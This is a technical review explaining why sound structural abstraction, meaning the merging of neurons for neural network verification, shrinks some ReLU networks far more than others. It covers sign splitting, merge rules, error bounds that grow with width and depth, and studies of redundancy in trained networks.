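# Why abstraction shrinks some neural networks and not others: redundancy, width, weight signs and training

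## What abstracting a neural network means and how its success is measured

Neural network verification means trying to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some range, including untested ones. A typical requirement is that a collision-avoidance network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and straight ahead. The computation needed for such proofs grows steeply with the size of the network. One way to reduce it is sound abstraction, which replaces the network with a simpler one built so that a proof about the simpler one also holds for the original. Abstraction removes most of the neurons from some networks but almost none from others, and sometimes the "abstract" network is larger than the original.

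Researchers have worked on verification for years, but Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call it an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The competition's benchmarks range from networks with a few hundred parameters to an image classifier with 138 million.

### Networks and queries

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result. Most work on abstraction concerns the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron is therefore either on or off, and it is linear in each state, but it is hard to analyze because its state depends on the input.

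A verification query consists of a network N, a condition P on the input, and a condition Q on the output. By convention, Q describes the forbidden output. The verifier searches for an input that satisfies P and whose output satisfies Q. Such an input is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds. A common assumption is that the network has a single output y and that Q has the form y > c for some constant c. This loses little generality, because a few extra neurons at the end of the network can encode comparisons between several outputs.

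Most experiments on abstraction use the same few networks. The best known come from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had a lookup table of over 2 GB that mapped sensor readings to turning advisories, and they trained 45 small networks to replace it. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds), six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, written 6×50, and five outputs that score the possible advisories. The 2026 competition still included 186 ACAS Xu queries.

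The other commonly used networks classify images. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 28×28 grey pixels, which give 784 inputs. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, with 32×32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 inputs. For both, researchers train fully connected networks, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer, and convolutional networks, in which each neuron takes input from a small patch and many neurons share the same weights. The usual query is about robustness, namely whether changing each pixel value of a correctly classified image by at most some perturbation radius can change the label the network gives it.

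### Why the number of neurons matters

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all cases. The naive approach solves a separate linear problem for each combination of ReLU states. Each ReLU has two states, so a network with n ReLUs produces up to 2ⁿ problems, or about 10⁹⁰ for one ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs.

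Verifiers avoid most of this by computing a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the sum that enters each neuron, given the input region. If l is above zero, the neuron is on for every input in the region, and if u is below zero, it is always off. In both cases the neuron is called stable, and the verifier can treat it as linear. Only unstable neurons, those with l < 0 < u, require splitting into cases. Katz and colleagues often found that after they had split on about a tenth of the ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network, the bounds determined whether each of the others was on or off.

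The neuron count limits how hard a verification query can be, but the query's actual difficulty depends more on the number of unstable neurons. Stability depends on the query as well as the network, because widening the input region can make a stable neuron unstable.

The leading tools of 2026 build on this. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, encloses each unstable ReLU between linear bounds, pushes those bounds through the network, and splits neurons into their two states where the result is too loose. Li, Song and Li (2026) point out in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* that this is also abstraction, but of the values that neurons take. It leaves the network's architecture unchanged, whereas structural abstraction merges neurons, and it is the success of structural abstraction that varies so much from one network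 to the next. The two can be combined by running a verifier of the first kind on a network that merging has already shrunk.

### The abstraction-refinement loop

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, set out the basic procedure for ReLU networks. Call the abstract network A. Its construction must guarantee that A(x) ≥ N(x) for every input x. Then if A never exceeds the threshold c anywhere in the input region, N cannot exceed it either. A network with this guarantee is an over-approximation of the original. The loop goes like this:

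1. Merge neurons of N to obtain a smaller network A.
2. Run the verifier on A with the same P and Q. If it finds no counterexample, stop: the property holds for N.
3. If it finds one, feed that input to the original network. If N also gives a forbidden output, stop: the violation is real.
4. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, a product of the merging alone. Split one or more merged neurons, so that A moves closer to N, and go back to step 2.

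Step 3 is cheap, because it takes a single evaluation of N. Nearly all the time goes into step 2.

Elboher and colleagues give a small example of when the loop is needed. Suppose that on some input the original network N outputs 3 and the abstract network A outputs 5. If the goal is to prove that the output is never above 10, this error does no harm, and the proof succeeds as long as A stays at or below 10 on the rest of the region. If the goal is to prove that the output is never above 4, the same input is a counterexample for A but not for N, so the proof fails even though the property may well be true of N. After a split that lowers A's output to 3.5, this input is no longer a counterexample. How much merging a network tolerates therefore depends partly on the margin by which it satisfies the property.

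The loop always ends if the verifier does. All merging happens at the start and later steps only split, so in the worst case the splits rebuild the original network.

That worst case is easy to reach, even in a very small network. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with one input and two hidden neurons. The input weights are 10 and 1 and the output weights are 3 and 4, so for positive inputs N(x) = 30x + 4x = 34x. For inputs from 20 to 21, the output lies between 680 and 714, so the requirement "never above 800" holds. Merging the two neurons gives one with input weight 10 (the larger of the two) and output weight 7 (their sum), so A(x) = 70x, which runs from 1,400 to 1,470. Since this is above 800 throughout the region, every input there is a spurious counterexample. The only possible split restores N, so the whole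 procedure takes longer than verifying N directly. If the requirement had been "never above 1,500", verifying the merged network would have proved it at the first attempt.

A second way to build an over-approximation works with sets of outputs. Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, construct a reduced network whose possible outputs over an input region include all those of the original. If none of the reduced network's outputs is unsafe, none of the original's is either. This guarantee holds only for inputs in the region used to build the reduced network. Their refinement is also simpler. They start with a small share of the neurons, increase it whenever the proof fails, and use the original network if no smaller one is enough.

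### Three measures that can disagree

The simplest measure of success is the reduction rate, the share of hidden neurons removed. (Ladner and Althoff use the same term for the share that *remains*, so a lower figure in their work means a greater reduction.) The rate depends on which network is taken as the starting point. Elboher and colleagues first copy neurons so that each copy pushes the output in one direction only, which can make the network four times as large. An ACAS Xu network can grow from 300 hidden neurons to as many as 1,200 before merging. Reducing 1,200 neurons to 400 removes two-thirds of them but still leaves more than the original 300.

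A more serious problem is that an abstract network can be small but too inaccurate to prove anything. With that method, one can always merge neurons until each hidden layer has at most four, whatever the original network. Ladner and Althoff mention a rival method that shrinks ACAS Xu networks to ten neurons in total, but the radius of the output ranges reaches 10¹⁷, which is too large to prove any useful property.

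The second measure is therefore the number of queries proved, which can be counted in two ways. One count covers only the queries that the reduced network settles by itself, as when Ladner and Althoff report the share of images that remain verifiable after merging. The other covers all queries that the full loop settles, including through refinement. Since the loop can always return to the original network, this second count means little without a time limit, and a method that "fails" on a query has usually run out of time.

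The third measure is total time, including every failed attempt on a network that turned out too coarse. Elboher and colleagues compared merging as far as possible at the start with a careful variant that stops merging once sample inputs begin to violate the property. The careful variant was almost always slower, although they had expected it to be faster because it should need fewer refinements. This may be because very coarse networks are so quick to check that several extra rounds add little time. The median time usually reported covers only queries that both methods solved, so it leaves out any that abstraction failed to solve.

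In both of the same authors' ACAS Xu experiments, different measures of success gave conflicting results. On queries about the advisories themselves, the verifier with abstraction solved more queries than the verifier alone, and solved them faster, yet the final abstract networks were larger on average than the originals. The authors guess that these networks were easier to verify because many of the original neurons were still merged. On robustness queries, the final networks were much smaller and the typical query took far less time, but the verifier solved fewer queries with abstraction than without it.

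### Why test accuracy is not enough

Engineers have long shrunk networks for other reasons, mostly to save memory and computing time on small devices. They prune a network by deleting weights or neurons, or quantize it by storing the weights with fewer digits. The smaller network is often nearly as accurate as the original on test data, but verifying it does not by itself verify the original.

Matching test accuracy does not make a proof about the pruned network hold for the original. Test accuracy depends only on which label scores highest at each of finitely many inputs, while a verification query covers every point of a continuous region. Two networks can agree on the whole test set even though one has a counterexample elsewhere in the region, and a proof about the pruned network would not rule out a counterexample in the original. More testing does not solve this. Katz and colleagues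 note that earlier certification of the collision-avoidance system included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which still could not show that a continuous network has no faulty behaviour. A bound on the difference between the two networks that holds across the region would solve it. Ordinary pruning and quantization do not provide such a bound, so Ladner and Althoff rule them out for verification.

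Merging neurons does not automatically provide such a bound. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) merges two neurons when their outputs on a batch of sample inputs are close to proportional, apart from a constant shift, and they are rarely in different on/off states. This is good evidence that the neurons behave similarly, but it does not guarantee that they do so on inputs outside the batch. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) also merges similar neurons, but it compares computed bounds that hold for the entire input region, and it gives the next layer of the abstract network an error term wide enough to contain the original's values. It also produces a proof that the abstract network is an over-approximation.

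The error term can limit how much a network shrinks. Ladner and Althoff cite an earlier clustering method that shrank networks a great deal when it only had to match the original on data, but removed just 10 to 20% of the neurons when it had to give formal guarantees. Neurons that look redundant on samples may still differ too much somewhere in the region to be merged with an acceptable error.

Ladner and Althoff's method keeps its guarantees, but its results are also uneven. It removed roughly 85 to 95% of the neurons from three fully connected MNIST networks and still verified every test image. It removed less than 40% on an ACAS Xu query. The comparison is loose because the input regions and properties differ as well as the networks. Still, both architectures are ordinary ReLU networks, so the large gap raises the question of which differences between them matter.

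## What the theory predicts about weight signs, similarity, width and depth

The abstraction method of Elboher and colleagues depends on a guarantee that merging neurons can only raise the network's output. This guarantee doesn't hold in an ordinary network, because a typical neuron has both positive and negative outgoing weights, so raising its value raises the output along some paths and lowers it along others. The method therefore copies neurons before merging them. The amount of copying required depends on the weight signs, and the accuracy lost in merging depends on how similar the neurons are.

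### Sign splitting

The construction starts from a ReLU network with a single output y and copies its hidden neurons in two passes:

1. Give each hidden neuron two copies. Both keep all the incoming weights, so they compute the same value as the original. One copy keeps only the positive outgoing weights, and the other keeps only the negative ones.
2. Work backwards from the output, labelling each neuron as increasing (raising its value can only raise y) or decreasing (raising its value can only lower y). The output itself is increasing. Once a layer has its labels, split each neuron in the layer before it again, so that one copy feeds only increasing neurons and the other only decreasing ones. A copy with positive weights takes the label of the neurons it feeds, and a copy with negative weights takes the opposite label.

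The new network computes exactly the same function as the original, with at most four copies of each hidden neuron. The number of copies a neuron needs depends on its outgoing weights. If the network has one output, each neuron in the last hidden layer has only one outgoing weight and needs only one copy, so a network with a single hidden layer does not grow. Growth is hard to avoid in earlier layers. If the neurons of the next layer exist in both increasing and decreasing copies, a neuron with at least one positive and one negative outgoing weight needs all four copies. If the signs of 50 outgoing weights were coin flips, the chance that all would have the same sign would be about 2 in 10¹⁵.

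When every neuron needs four copies, the abstract network is smaller than the original only if the merged groups contain more than four neurons on average. Merging nearly identical neurons in pairs would still leave the network twice its original size.

A network with one output and no negative weights after the first hidden layer needs no copied neurons. Every neuron in the last hidden layer feeds the output y through a non-negative weight, so it is increasing. Every neuron in the layer before feeds only increasing neurons, again through non-negative weights, so it is increasing too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first hidden layer. Because all the hidden neurons are increasing, any two in the same layer are allowed to merge. The weights from the inputs to the first hidden layer can have any sign, but restricting the later weights reduces the range of functions the network can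 represent.

The number of copies each neuron needs depends on the query as well as the network. A robustness query compares two outputs by giving one of them a negative weight. The hidden neurons of an otherwise non-negative network then feed both increasing and decreasing neurons, so each needs two copies.

Two copies of each neuron would be enough for any network, because the soundness argument below uses only the increasing and decreasing labels. One copy could keep the positive weights to increasing neurons and the negative weights to decreasing ones, since both raise y, and the other could keep the rest. Splitting by weight sign is not needed for soundness, although it leaves more neurons separate when the method merges as far as it can.

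### The merge rule and why similar weights matter

Two neurons can merge if they are in the same layer and have the same labels. The merged neuron gets its weights as follows:

- Each incoming weight is the larger of the two original weights if the neurons are increasing, and the smaller of the two if they are decreasing.
- Each outgoing weight is the sum of the two original weights.

When two increasing neurons are merged, the inputs from the previous layer are multiplied by the larger weights. These inputs are ReLU outputs, so none is negative, and the weighted sum is at least as large as either original sum. ReLU preserves this order, so the merged neuron's value is at least as high as each value it replaces. Since the merged neuron also carries the outgoing weights of both, y is at least as high as before. For decreasing neurons, the merged value is at most as high as either original,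 so y is again at least as high as before. Repeating the argument for every merge gives A(x) ≥ N(x) for all x.

The argument fails if an incoming value can be negative, because a larger weight then gives a smaller product. This can happen in the first hidden layer, which receives the network's inputs directly. If each input has a known lower bound, one can subtract that bound from the input and adjust the neurons' constants to compensate.

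A small calculation shows how much a merge costs. Let both inputs equal 1 and let all outgoing weights equal 1.

| Incoming weights of the two neurons | Original values | Original total | Merged weights | Merged total | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) and (2.1, −0.9) | 1 and 1.2 | 2.2 | (2.1, −0.9) | 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 | 0.2 |
| (2, −1) and (−1, 2) | 1 and 1 | 2 | (2, 2) | 2 × 4 = 8 | 6 |

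The neurons in the second row have the same value at this input, yet merging them introduces thirty times as much error. Under this rule, the error depends on whether the incoming weights agree one by one, and similar activations on some inputs are not enough to keep it small. One of the heuristics from Elboher and colleagues therefore merges the pair of neurons with the smallest maximum difference between corresponding incoming weights.

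The rule can also miss neurons that are duplicates up to scale. In the two-neuron example from Cohen and colleagues, with input weights 10 and 1 and output weights 3 and 4, merging turned 34x into 70x. Multiplying the second neuron's input weight by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged, because ReLU(10z) = 10 × ReLU(z). Now both input weights are 10, the output weights are 3 and 0.4, and merging gives 3.4 × 10x = 34x, with no error. The whole overshoot therefore came from how the network divided its weights between layers. Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023), in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, note that earlier grouping methods miss such scaled copies. Their tool, LiNNA, covers this case by replacing a neuron with a linear combination of several others in its layer.

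### Width alone does not help

A wide layer has more neurons to merge, but how well it abstracts depends on how similar the extra neurons are. The following calculation uses random weights to illustrate this and does not describe a trained network.

Suppose the previous layer has d neurons, all with the same non-negative value c. The next layer has n neurons with the same labels, and their incoming weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The sum entering an original neuron has d terms of random sign that mostly cancel, so its typical size is c × s × √d. Merging all n neurons replaces each of the d weights with the largest of n draws. Call the expected maximum of n standard normal draws m(n). The merged weights are nearly all positive, so they add up instead of cancelling, and the sum entering the merged neuron is about c × s × d × m(n).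 Dividing by the typical original size gives

√d × m(n).

For d = n = 50, m(n) is about 2.25 and the ratio is 7.07 × 2.25, or about 16. For d = n = 1,000, m(n) is about 3.24 and the ratio is 31.6 × 3.24, or about 100. Individual draws stay close to these averages of m(n), with a standard deviation below 0.5. So the wider network is about six times worse in this setting.

Merging fewer neurons does not solve the problem. For a single pair, m(2) is about 0.56, which gives a ratio of 4 when the previous layer has 50 neurons and 18 when it has 1,000. The damage comes from rounding up d separate weights, where d is the width of the previous layer.

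Real neurons are not independent, and the same formula shows how similar they must be for merging to add little error. If the n neurons share one set of weights and differ only by independent noise with a standard deviation of q × s, the merged sum exceeds the shared one by q × √d × m(n) in the same units. To keep this excess below a tenth, q has to be under about 0.6% for d = n = 50 and under 0.1% for d = n = 1,000. Extra width therefore helps this kind of merging only if training fills it with near-copies, and the copies have to be closer in a wider network. How much redundancy trained networks contain has to be measured.

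Width must eventually help in one case, when the previous layer is small and stays the same size. In ACAS Xu, for example, each neuron in the first hidden layer has five input weights and a constant. If all six values lie between −1 and 1, dividing each range into four intervals of length 0.5 gives 4⁶ = 4,096 cells, and two neurons in the same cell differ by at most 0.5 in each value. So 4,096 groups are enough for each combination of labels, however wide the layer becomes. For an MNIST network with 784 inputs, the same calculation gives 4⁷⁸⁵ cells, so it guarantees no reduction at any realistic width.

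A result in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) lets this kind of argument continue into deeper layers. A bisimulation groups the neurons of each layer so that merging each group leaves the network's function unchanged. Neurons in the same group need the same activation function, the same constant, and the same total incoming weight from each group of the previous layer, but their individual weights can differ. For example, if two neurons in one layer always have equal values, a neuron that receives weights 1 and 3 from them behaves exactly like one that receives 2 and 2, since both totals are 4. After the first layer has shrunk to a few groups, a few totals describe each neuron in the second layer, however many neurons the first layer had originally. But these totals can grow with width unless the individual weights shrink.

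Prabhakar gives an algorithm that finds the smallest network obtainable in this way. It starts with all neurons of a layer in one group and splits groups until the conditions hold. But in many networks, few neurons satisfy the conditions exactly. The approximate version lets constants and totals differ by up to a tolerance δ. This version has no unique best answer, because a neuron can be within δ of two others that are too far from each other to share a group.

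### Other activation functions and merging without copies

Sign splitting relies on ReLU never decreasing as its input grows and never giving a negative value. *Abstract Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2020) studies a method that needs no copies. When it merges neurons, it replaces each set of corresponding weights with a range that covers them, and it multiplies the outgoing ranges by the number of neurons merged. The abstract network's output is the set of all outputs that weights within these ranges can produce.

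They prove that this is sound for activation functions that are continuous and never negative, and that for any activation function that takes both positive and negative values, the construction fails on some network. Their example has two hidden neurons with input weights 1 and −1 and uses a leaky ReLU, which halves negative values instead of setting them to zero. For the input 1, the hidden values are 1 and −0.5, and the three outputs are 0.5, 1 and −0.5. Merging the neurons leaves one hidden value, and all the outgoing weight ranges are non-negative, so the abstract network's outputs can never have opposite signs and cannot include the true output.

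The method still works with activation functions that can go negative, provided the activations have a known lower limit over the input region. One can shift them all above zero and subtract the shift again in the next layer. This requires at most one extra neuron per layer. For tanh, the lower limit is always −1.

Avoiding copies does not reduce the precision lost by merging dissimilar neurons. For the two pairs in the table above, weight ranges give a total between 2 and 2.4 for the similar pair and between 0 and 8 for the dissimilar one, with the same upper ends as the max rule. Weight signs therefore affect how large the network becomes before merging, but neurons still need to be similar to merge well, with or without splitting.

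### Three error bounds and what they predict for depth

Some methods keep one or a few neurons from a group to stand in for the rest. The reduced network's output can then be higher or lower than the original's, so a proof about the reduced network carries over to the original only with a bound on the error. Three published bounds have a similar form, in which each layer adds some new error and multiplies the error from earlier layers.

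Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues (2020), in *DeepAbstract*, group neurons that have similar activations on a data set and keep one representative per group. Let ε be the largest distance between a neuron and its representative, and let W be the matrix of weights from one layer to the next. Their bound is

error in next layer ≤ |W × error in this layer| + ε.

It holds only for inputs in the data set. Applying it over several layers requires replacing the weights with their absolute values, because only the size of the inherited error is known, not its sign.

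Chau and colleagues turn a similar recursion into a formula for their linear combinations. For a network with L layers, counting input and output, the output error is at most

b × (1 − a^(L−1)) / (1 − a), with a = λ(‖W‖ + η) and b = λ‖W‖ε.

λ limits the slope of the activation function and equals 1 for ReLU. ‖W‖ is the size of the weight matrix, computed by summing absolute weights. ε is again the largest replacement error, and η describes how strongly the linear combinations pass on errors from the neurons they use. The printed definition of η lets positive and negative coefficients cancel, but it should use their absolute values, because a combination such as three times one neuron minus three times another can triple an error. As the network gets deeper, the bound levels off if a is below 1 and grows geometrically if a is above 1.

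Prabhakar's bound for the approximate bisimulation is

b × ((2a)^k − 1) / (2a − 1), with a = λ × (layer width) × (largest absolute weight),

where k is the number of layers after the input. The printed formula has (2/a)^k, which Chau and colleagues take to be a typo for (2a)^k, and the recursion in Prabhakar's proof agrees with them. The factor b is proportional to the tolerance δ, but it also contains the number of groups, the size of the input, and a limit on how strongly the whole network can amplify a change in its input. Chau and colleagues object that this last quantity is hard to compute. In return, the bound works from the weights alone and covers every input, whereas theirs covers only a chosen set of inputs.

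Layer width appears explicitly only in Prabhakar's formula, but it affects the other two through their sums of absolute weights. The next table gives the results of all three for a simple artificial case in which every layer has n neurons and every weight has absolute value 1/√n, so that signals keep roughly the same size from layer to layer. The figures leave out η, which would only raise the bound of Chau and colleagues.

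| Width n | Hidden layers | Ashok and colleagues | Chau and colleagues | Prabhakar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1.1 × 10⁶ ε | 1.1 × 10⁷ ε | 6.7 × 10⁷ b |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1.0 × 10⁹ ε | 3.3 × 10¹⁰ ε | 6.5 × 10¹⁰ b |
| 100 | 12 | 1.1 × 10¹² ε | 1.1 × 10¹³ ε | 4.3 × 10¹⁵ b |

The last column is not directly comparable with the others, because b already contains further large factors. All three bounds get worse with width and much worse with depth. Making the network ten times wider multiplies them by about 1,000 to 3,000, and doubling the depth multiplies them by a million or more. With six hidden layers, doubling every weight multiplies each bound by roughly 60 or more.

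These numbers are so large because they are calculated by assuming that all errors line up in the worst possible way. Taken literally, they would rule out abstraction for almost any network. If the errors in a layer instead had independent random signs, a sum of n of them with weights of size 1/√n would be about as large as a single error, and the output error would be a few times ε at either width. Chau and colleagues found that errors in practice are far smaller than their bound. They removed 30% of the neurons from a 3×100 MNIST network and divided each neuron's error on test images by the largest error on the data used to build the abstraction. The average ratio was very small, but it was above 1 for some neurons and images.

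Errors in the sign-based method cannot cancel this way. The method makes every increasing neuron too high and every decreasing neuron too low, and sign splitting ensures that both kinds of error push y upward. The errors therefore add up as the worst-case recursion assumes, except where an inactive ReLU blocks them. The predicted harm from depth should be closer to the real harm for this method than for methods whose errors can go in either direction.

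Ashok and colleagues warn that their bounds may be too coarse to give meaningful guarantees, so they also try a more detailed calculation. They run the reduced network through DeepPoly, a verifier that computes lower and upper bounds for each neuron layer by layer. They then widen those bounds by ε at each merged neuron to obtain bounds for the original network. In a toy example, the reduced network gives the correct label a score of at least 5 and the other label at most 4. After widening, the scores are at least 5 − 2ε and at most 4 + ε, so the proof holds for the original network only if ε is below 1/3.

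The test used a 6×300 MNIST network and 200 images, 197 of which DeepPoly could verify on the original network. With 14.7% of the neurons removed, the proof carried over to the original for 195 images. With 18.1% removed it carried over for 63, and with 19.4% for none, although DeepPoly still verified the reduced network on 196. The last step removed only 25 more neurons, all from an early layer. This fits the recursion, because an early error passes through more weight matrices. Even the successful transfers assume that the distances ε, which come from a data set, also hold for every perturbed image.

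### Computing the error for one input region

A general error formula uses only a few summary figures about the weights, while a calculation for a particular set of inputs can use the whole network. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) defines the error as the distance between two networks' outputs for the same input, and computes it by reachability analysis, which encloses all the outputs that a set of inputs can produce. This avoids multiplying worst-case factors from layer to layer, but the computation has to include the original network, which was abstracted because of its size.

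Bounds for a region can also be used to choose which neurons to merge, as in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, and the neurons' weights then do not have to match. The dissimilar pair from before has incoming weights (2, −1) and (−1, 2). If each input varies by at most 0.01 around 1, both neurons stay between 0.97 and 1.03. Replacing each with that range gives a total between 1.94 and 2.06, while the true total lies between 1.98 and 2.02. The max rule allows totals up to 8.08 on the same region. The advantage shrinks as the region grows. If the inputs can vary by 0.5, each neuron's range is 0 to 2.5 and the total can reach 5, compared with a true maximum of 3.

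## Measurements of redundancy in trained networks

Extra width helps merging only if training makes the additional neurons near-copies of others. Several research groups have measured how much the neurons of trained networks overlap, for purposes other than verification. They found a lot of redundancy, but most of it is too loose for a sound abstraction method to use.

### Prunable and redundant neurons

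In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) investigated why very wide networks don't lose accuracy. They looked for two kinds of neuron that a network could do without. A set of neurons is prunable if deleting it barely changes the network's output on the data. A neuron is redundant if a linear combination of other neurons in its layer reproduces its activations on the data. For example, if three neurons always have the values a, b and a + b, any one of them is redundant, even if no two are similar. A tool such as LiNNA, which replaces neurons with linear combinations, could use this redundancy where a rule that merges similar pairs could not.

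To measure prunability, they deleted random sets of neurons and counted how many test images kept their label. The prunable share is the fraction of neurons they could delete before 20% of the labels changed. This test is lenient, because a network that labels one image in five differently is a poor substitute for the original in a proof. To measure redundancy, they applied principal component analysis to each layer's activations on the test set, which finds how few independent directions account for a given share of the variation. If a layer of 100 neurons needs 30 directions to account for 95% of the variation, the other 70 neurons count as redundant.

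Either property can occur without the other. Casper and colleagues start from a narrow network whose last hidden layer has activations u and output weights θ, and build networks twice as wide that compute the same function:

- **Prunable and redundant:** the layer contains u twice, with output weights θ for the first copy and 0 for the second.
- **Only prunable:** the second half of the layer contains new, unrelated activations, again with output weights of 0.
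- **Only redundant:** the layer contains u twice, with output weights ½(θ + b) and ½(θ − b) for some large number b. The weights add up to θ, but deleting one neuron shifts the output by roughly half of b times its activation.

In the last case the duplicates are exact, so merging them and summing their output weights would cause no error. The sign-based method of Elboher and colleagues would still not merge them, because with a single output, one copy has a positive output weight and the other a negative one, so they get opposite labels.

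A wide network can also produce the same outputs as a narrow one without having either kind of neuron. Suppose the first input always equals the parity of N other inputs (whether an even or odd number of them are 1). One neuron can read the answer from the first input, but a network could instead compute the parity from the others using 2^N neurons, and it would need them all.

### How the counts change with width

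Casper and colleagues expect that doubling the width of an untrained network with independent random weights will double its numbers of prunable and redundant neurons, leaving their shares unchanged. If the numbers more than double in trained networks, training must produce a larger share of such neurons in wider networks than in narrower ones.

The networks ranged in width from a quarter of the standard size to four times it. ResNet18 and Inception-v3, two convolutional networks, classified photographs from ImageNet. AlexNet and ResNet56 classified CIFAR-10 images, and small networks with one hidden layer learned synthetic data. The full Inception-v3 was too large to widen, so only one of its layers was widened. The number of redundant neurons and the number of prunable neurons each more than doubled with each doubling of width, except for redundant neurons in Inception-v3 and prunable neurons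 in ResNet56 when it learned random labels.

The number of remaining neurons also grew in every network, though it usually less than doubled. Suppose 40 of a layer's 100 neurons are redundant, and after the width is doubled, 100 of its 200 neurons are. The redundant share grows from 40% to 50%, but the number of remaining neurons also grows, from 60 to 100. A wider network can therefore have a higher reduction rate and still leave a larger network to verify.

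The starting weights affected which kind of neuron appeared. Casper and colleagues compared two sets of AlexNets that differed only in the variance of their initial weights. In one set, wider networks became much more robust to deletion, while correlations between neurons rose only slightly. In the other, correlations rose strongly and robustness rose less. Both sets kept their accuracy as the networks got wider, so accuracy can't be used to tell which kind of redundancy a network has. Depth had no consistent effect, and networks that had memorized random labels also developed both kinds of neuron.

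### The critical width

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, studied the last hidden layer more closely. They kept a random subset of its neurons, set the others to zero, and tested the network without retraining it. They did this for 500 random subsets of each size.

Above a critical size, a subset of the layer's neurons classified nearly all the training images correctly, and a linear map from its activations reconstructed the full layer almost perfectly. The small reconstruction errors were nearly uncorrelated between neurons. As subsets grew beyond this size, their test error approached that of a large ensemble of networks, and the gap shrank in proportion to 1/√(subset size), as errors do when one averages independent measurements.

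The authors call such a subset a clone. The number of separate clones in a layer is the layer's width divided by the critical size, so it grows linearly with width once the layer is wider than the critical size. The last column below gives this number.

| Network | Task | Width of last hidden layer | Critical size | Clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, four hidden layers | MNIST, odd or even digit | 512 | about 50 | about 10 |
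| Wide-ResNet-28 | CIFAR-10 | 512 | about 100 | about 5 |
| Wide-ResNet-28 | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 1,024 | about 200 | about 5 |

Clones appeared only when the network was trained with weight decay, a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero, and reached zero training error. Without weight decay, the reconstruction errors of the CIFAR-10 network stayed correlated. A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet still misclassified about 8% of its training images, and it had no clones even with 8,192 neurons in its last hidden layer. Widening only the last layer of a narrow network did not produce clones either.

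Casper and colleagues, by contrast, found that weight decay had only a modest effect on their counts. The two results are compatible because the measures differ. A few directions can account for 95% of a layer's variation while the remaining 5% is still correlated between neurons. Doimo and colleagues tested for that correlation.

Each "clone" is a group of neurons that carries the information of the entire layer, not a copy of a single neuron. Doimo and colleagues estimate that the activations of the CIFAR-10 layer vary along only about 12 dimensions. If each of its 512 neurons computed a different mixture of 12 quantities, a random subset of 100 would be enough to reconstruct the rest, even if no two neurons were alike. This kind of redundancy helps methods that use linear combinations, but it doesn't show that there are pairs of neurons to merge.

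### Typical error and worst-case error

Suppose k neurons in a layer carry the same signal, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of one unit, and each has an outgoing weight of 1. Replacing them all with k times the shared signal gives an error equal to the sum of the k noise terms. These mostly cancel, so the error's typical size is √k, or 10 units for 100 neurons.

A sound method cannot rely on this cancellation. If the only guarantee is that each noise term stays within three standard deviations, the method must allow for an error of 3k, or 300 units. The max rule makes the total about 250 units too high even on a typical input, because its merged neuron is at least as high as the highest of the originals, and the highest of 100 normal draws is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

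The gap between the typical error and the worst-case bound widens as groups get larger. It remains even if the outgoing weights are 1/k, so that the next layer averages the neurons. The typical error then falls to 1/√k, or 0.1 for 100 neurons, but the bound stays at 3 for any k, so the averaging that makes wide networks more accurate does not tighten it.

The true worst case may be well below 300. All the noise terms depend on the same input, and perhaps no input pushes them all to their limits at once. Proving this would require tracking how each neuron depends on the input, which is much of the work that abstraction was meant to avoid.

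### Do small input regions solve the problem?

One could object that a robustness query covers only a tiny region, in which the noise hardly changes. The noise at the centre of the region is known, so the merged neuron's constant can include it, and only changes within the region affect the bound. If each noise term can change by at most d standard deviations, the bound for k neurons is k × d. For 100 neurons, this is below the typical error of 10 units if d is below 0.1.

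The objection is right for small enough regions, but a small change to each pixel can still change a neuron's sum a lot. If a neuron has 784 inputs and its weights all have absolute value 1/28, moving each pixel up or down by 0.01 at random typically changes the sum by about 0.01. If each pixel instead moves in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, the sum changes by 0.28.

Small regions also help when there is no redundancy, as in the earlier example of two dissimilar neurons replaced by their ranges. The success of a method that relies on such ranges is therefore weak evidence that a network contains duplicates.

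Merging two neurons can cause a large error even when they are very similar. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, found that training often makes the input weights of two neurons nearly equal while their output weights grow large with opposite signs. The network then relies on the tiny difference between the neurons. For example, if their values are 1.00 and 1.01 and their output weights are 100 and −99, together they contribute 100 − 99.99 = 0.01. Replacing both values with their average, 1.005, and adding the output weights gives 1.005, which is about a hundred times too large. Keeping the neurons separate but giving each a range of values doesn't solve this, because if each value can vary by 0.001, the output is uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction.

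This resembles the "only redundant" construction of Casper and colleagues, but it arises during training and the duplicates are not exact. Martinelli and colleagues mostly trained small networks with smooth activation functions to fit numerical targets, so it isn't clear how common such pairs are in ReLU classifiers. They expect weight penalties to limit the growth of the output weights.

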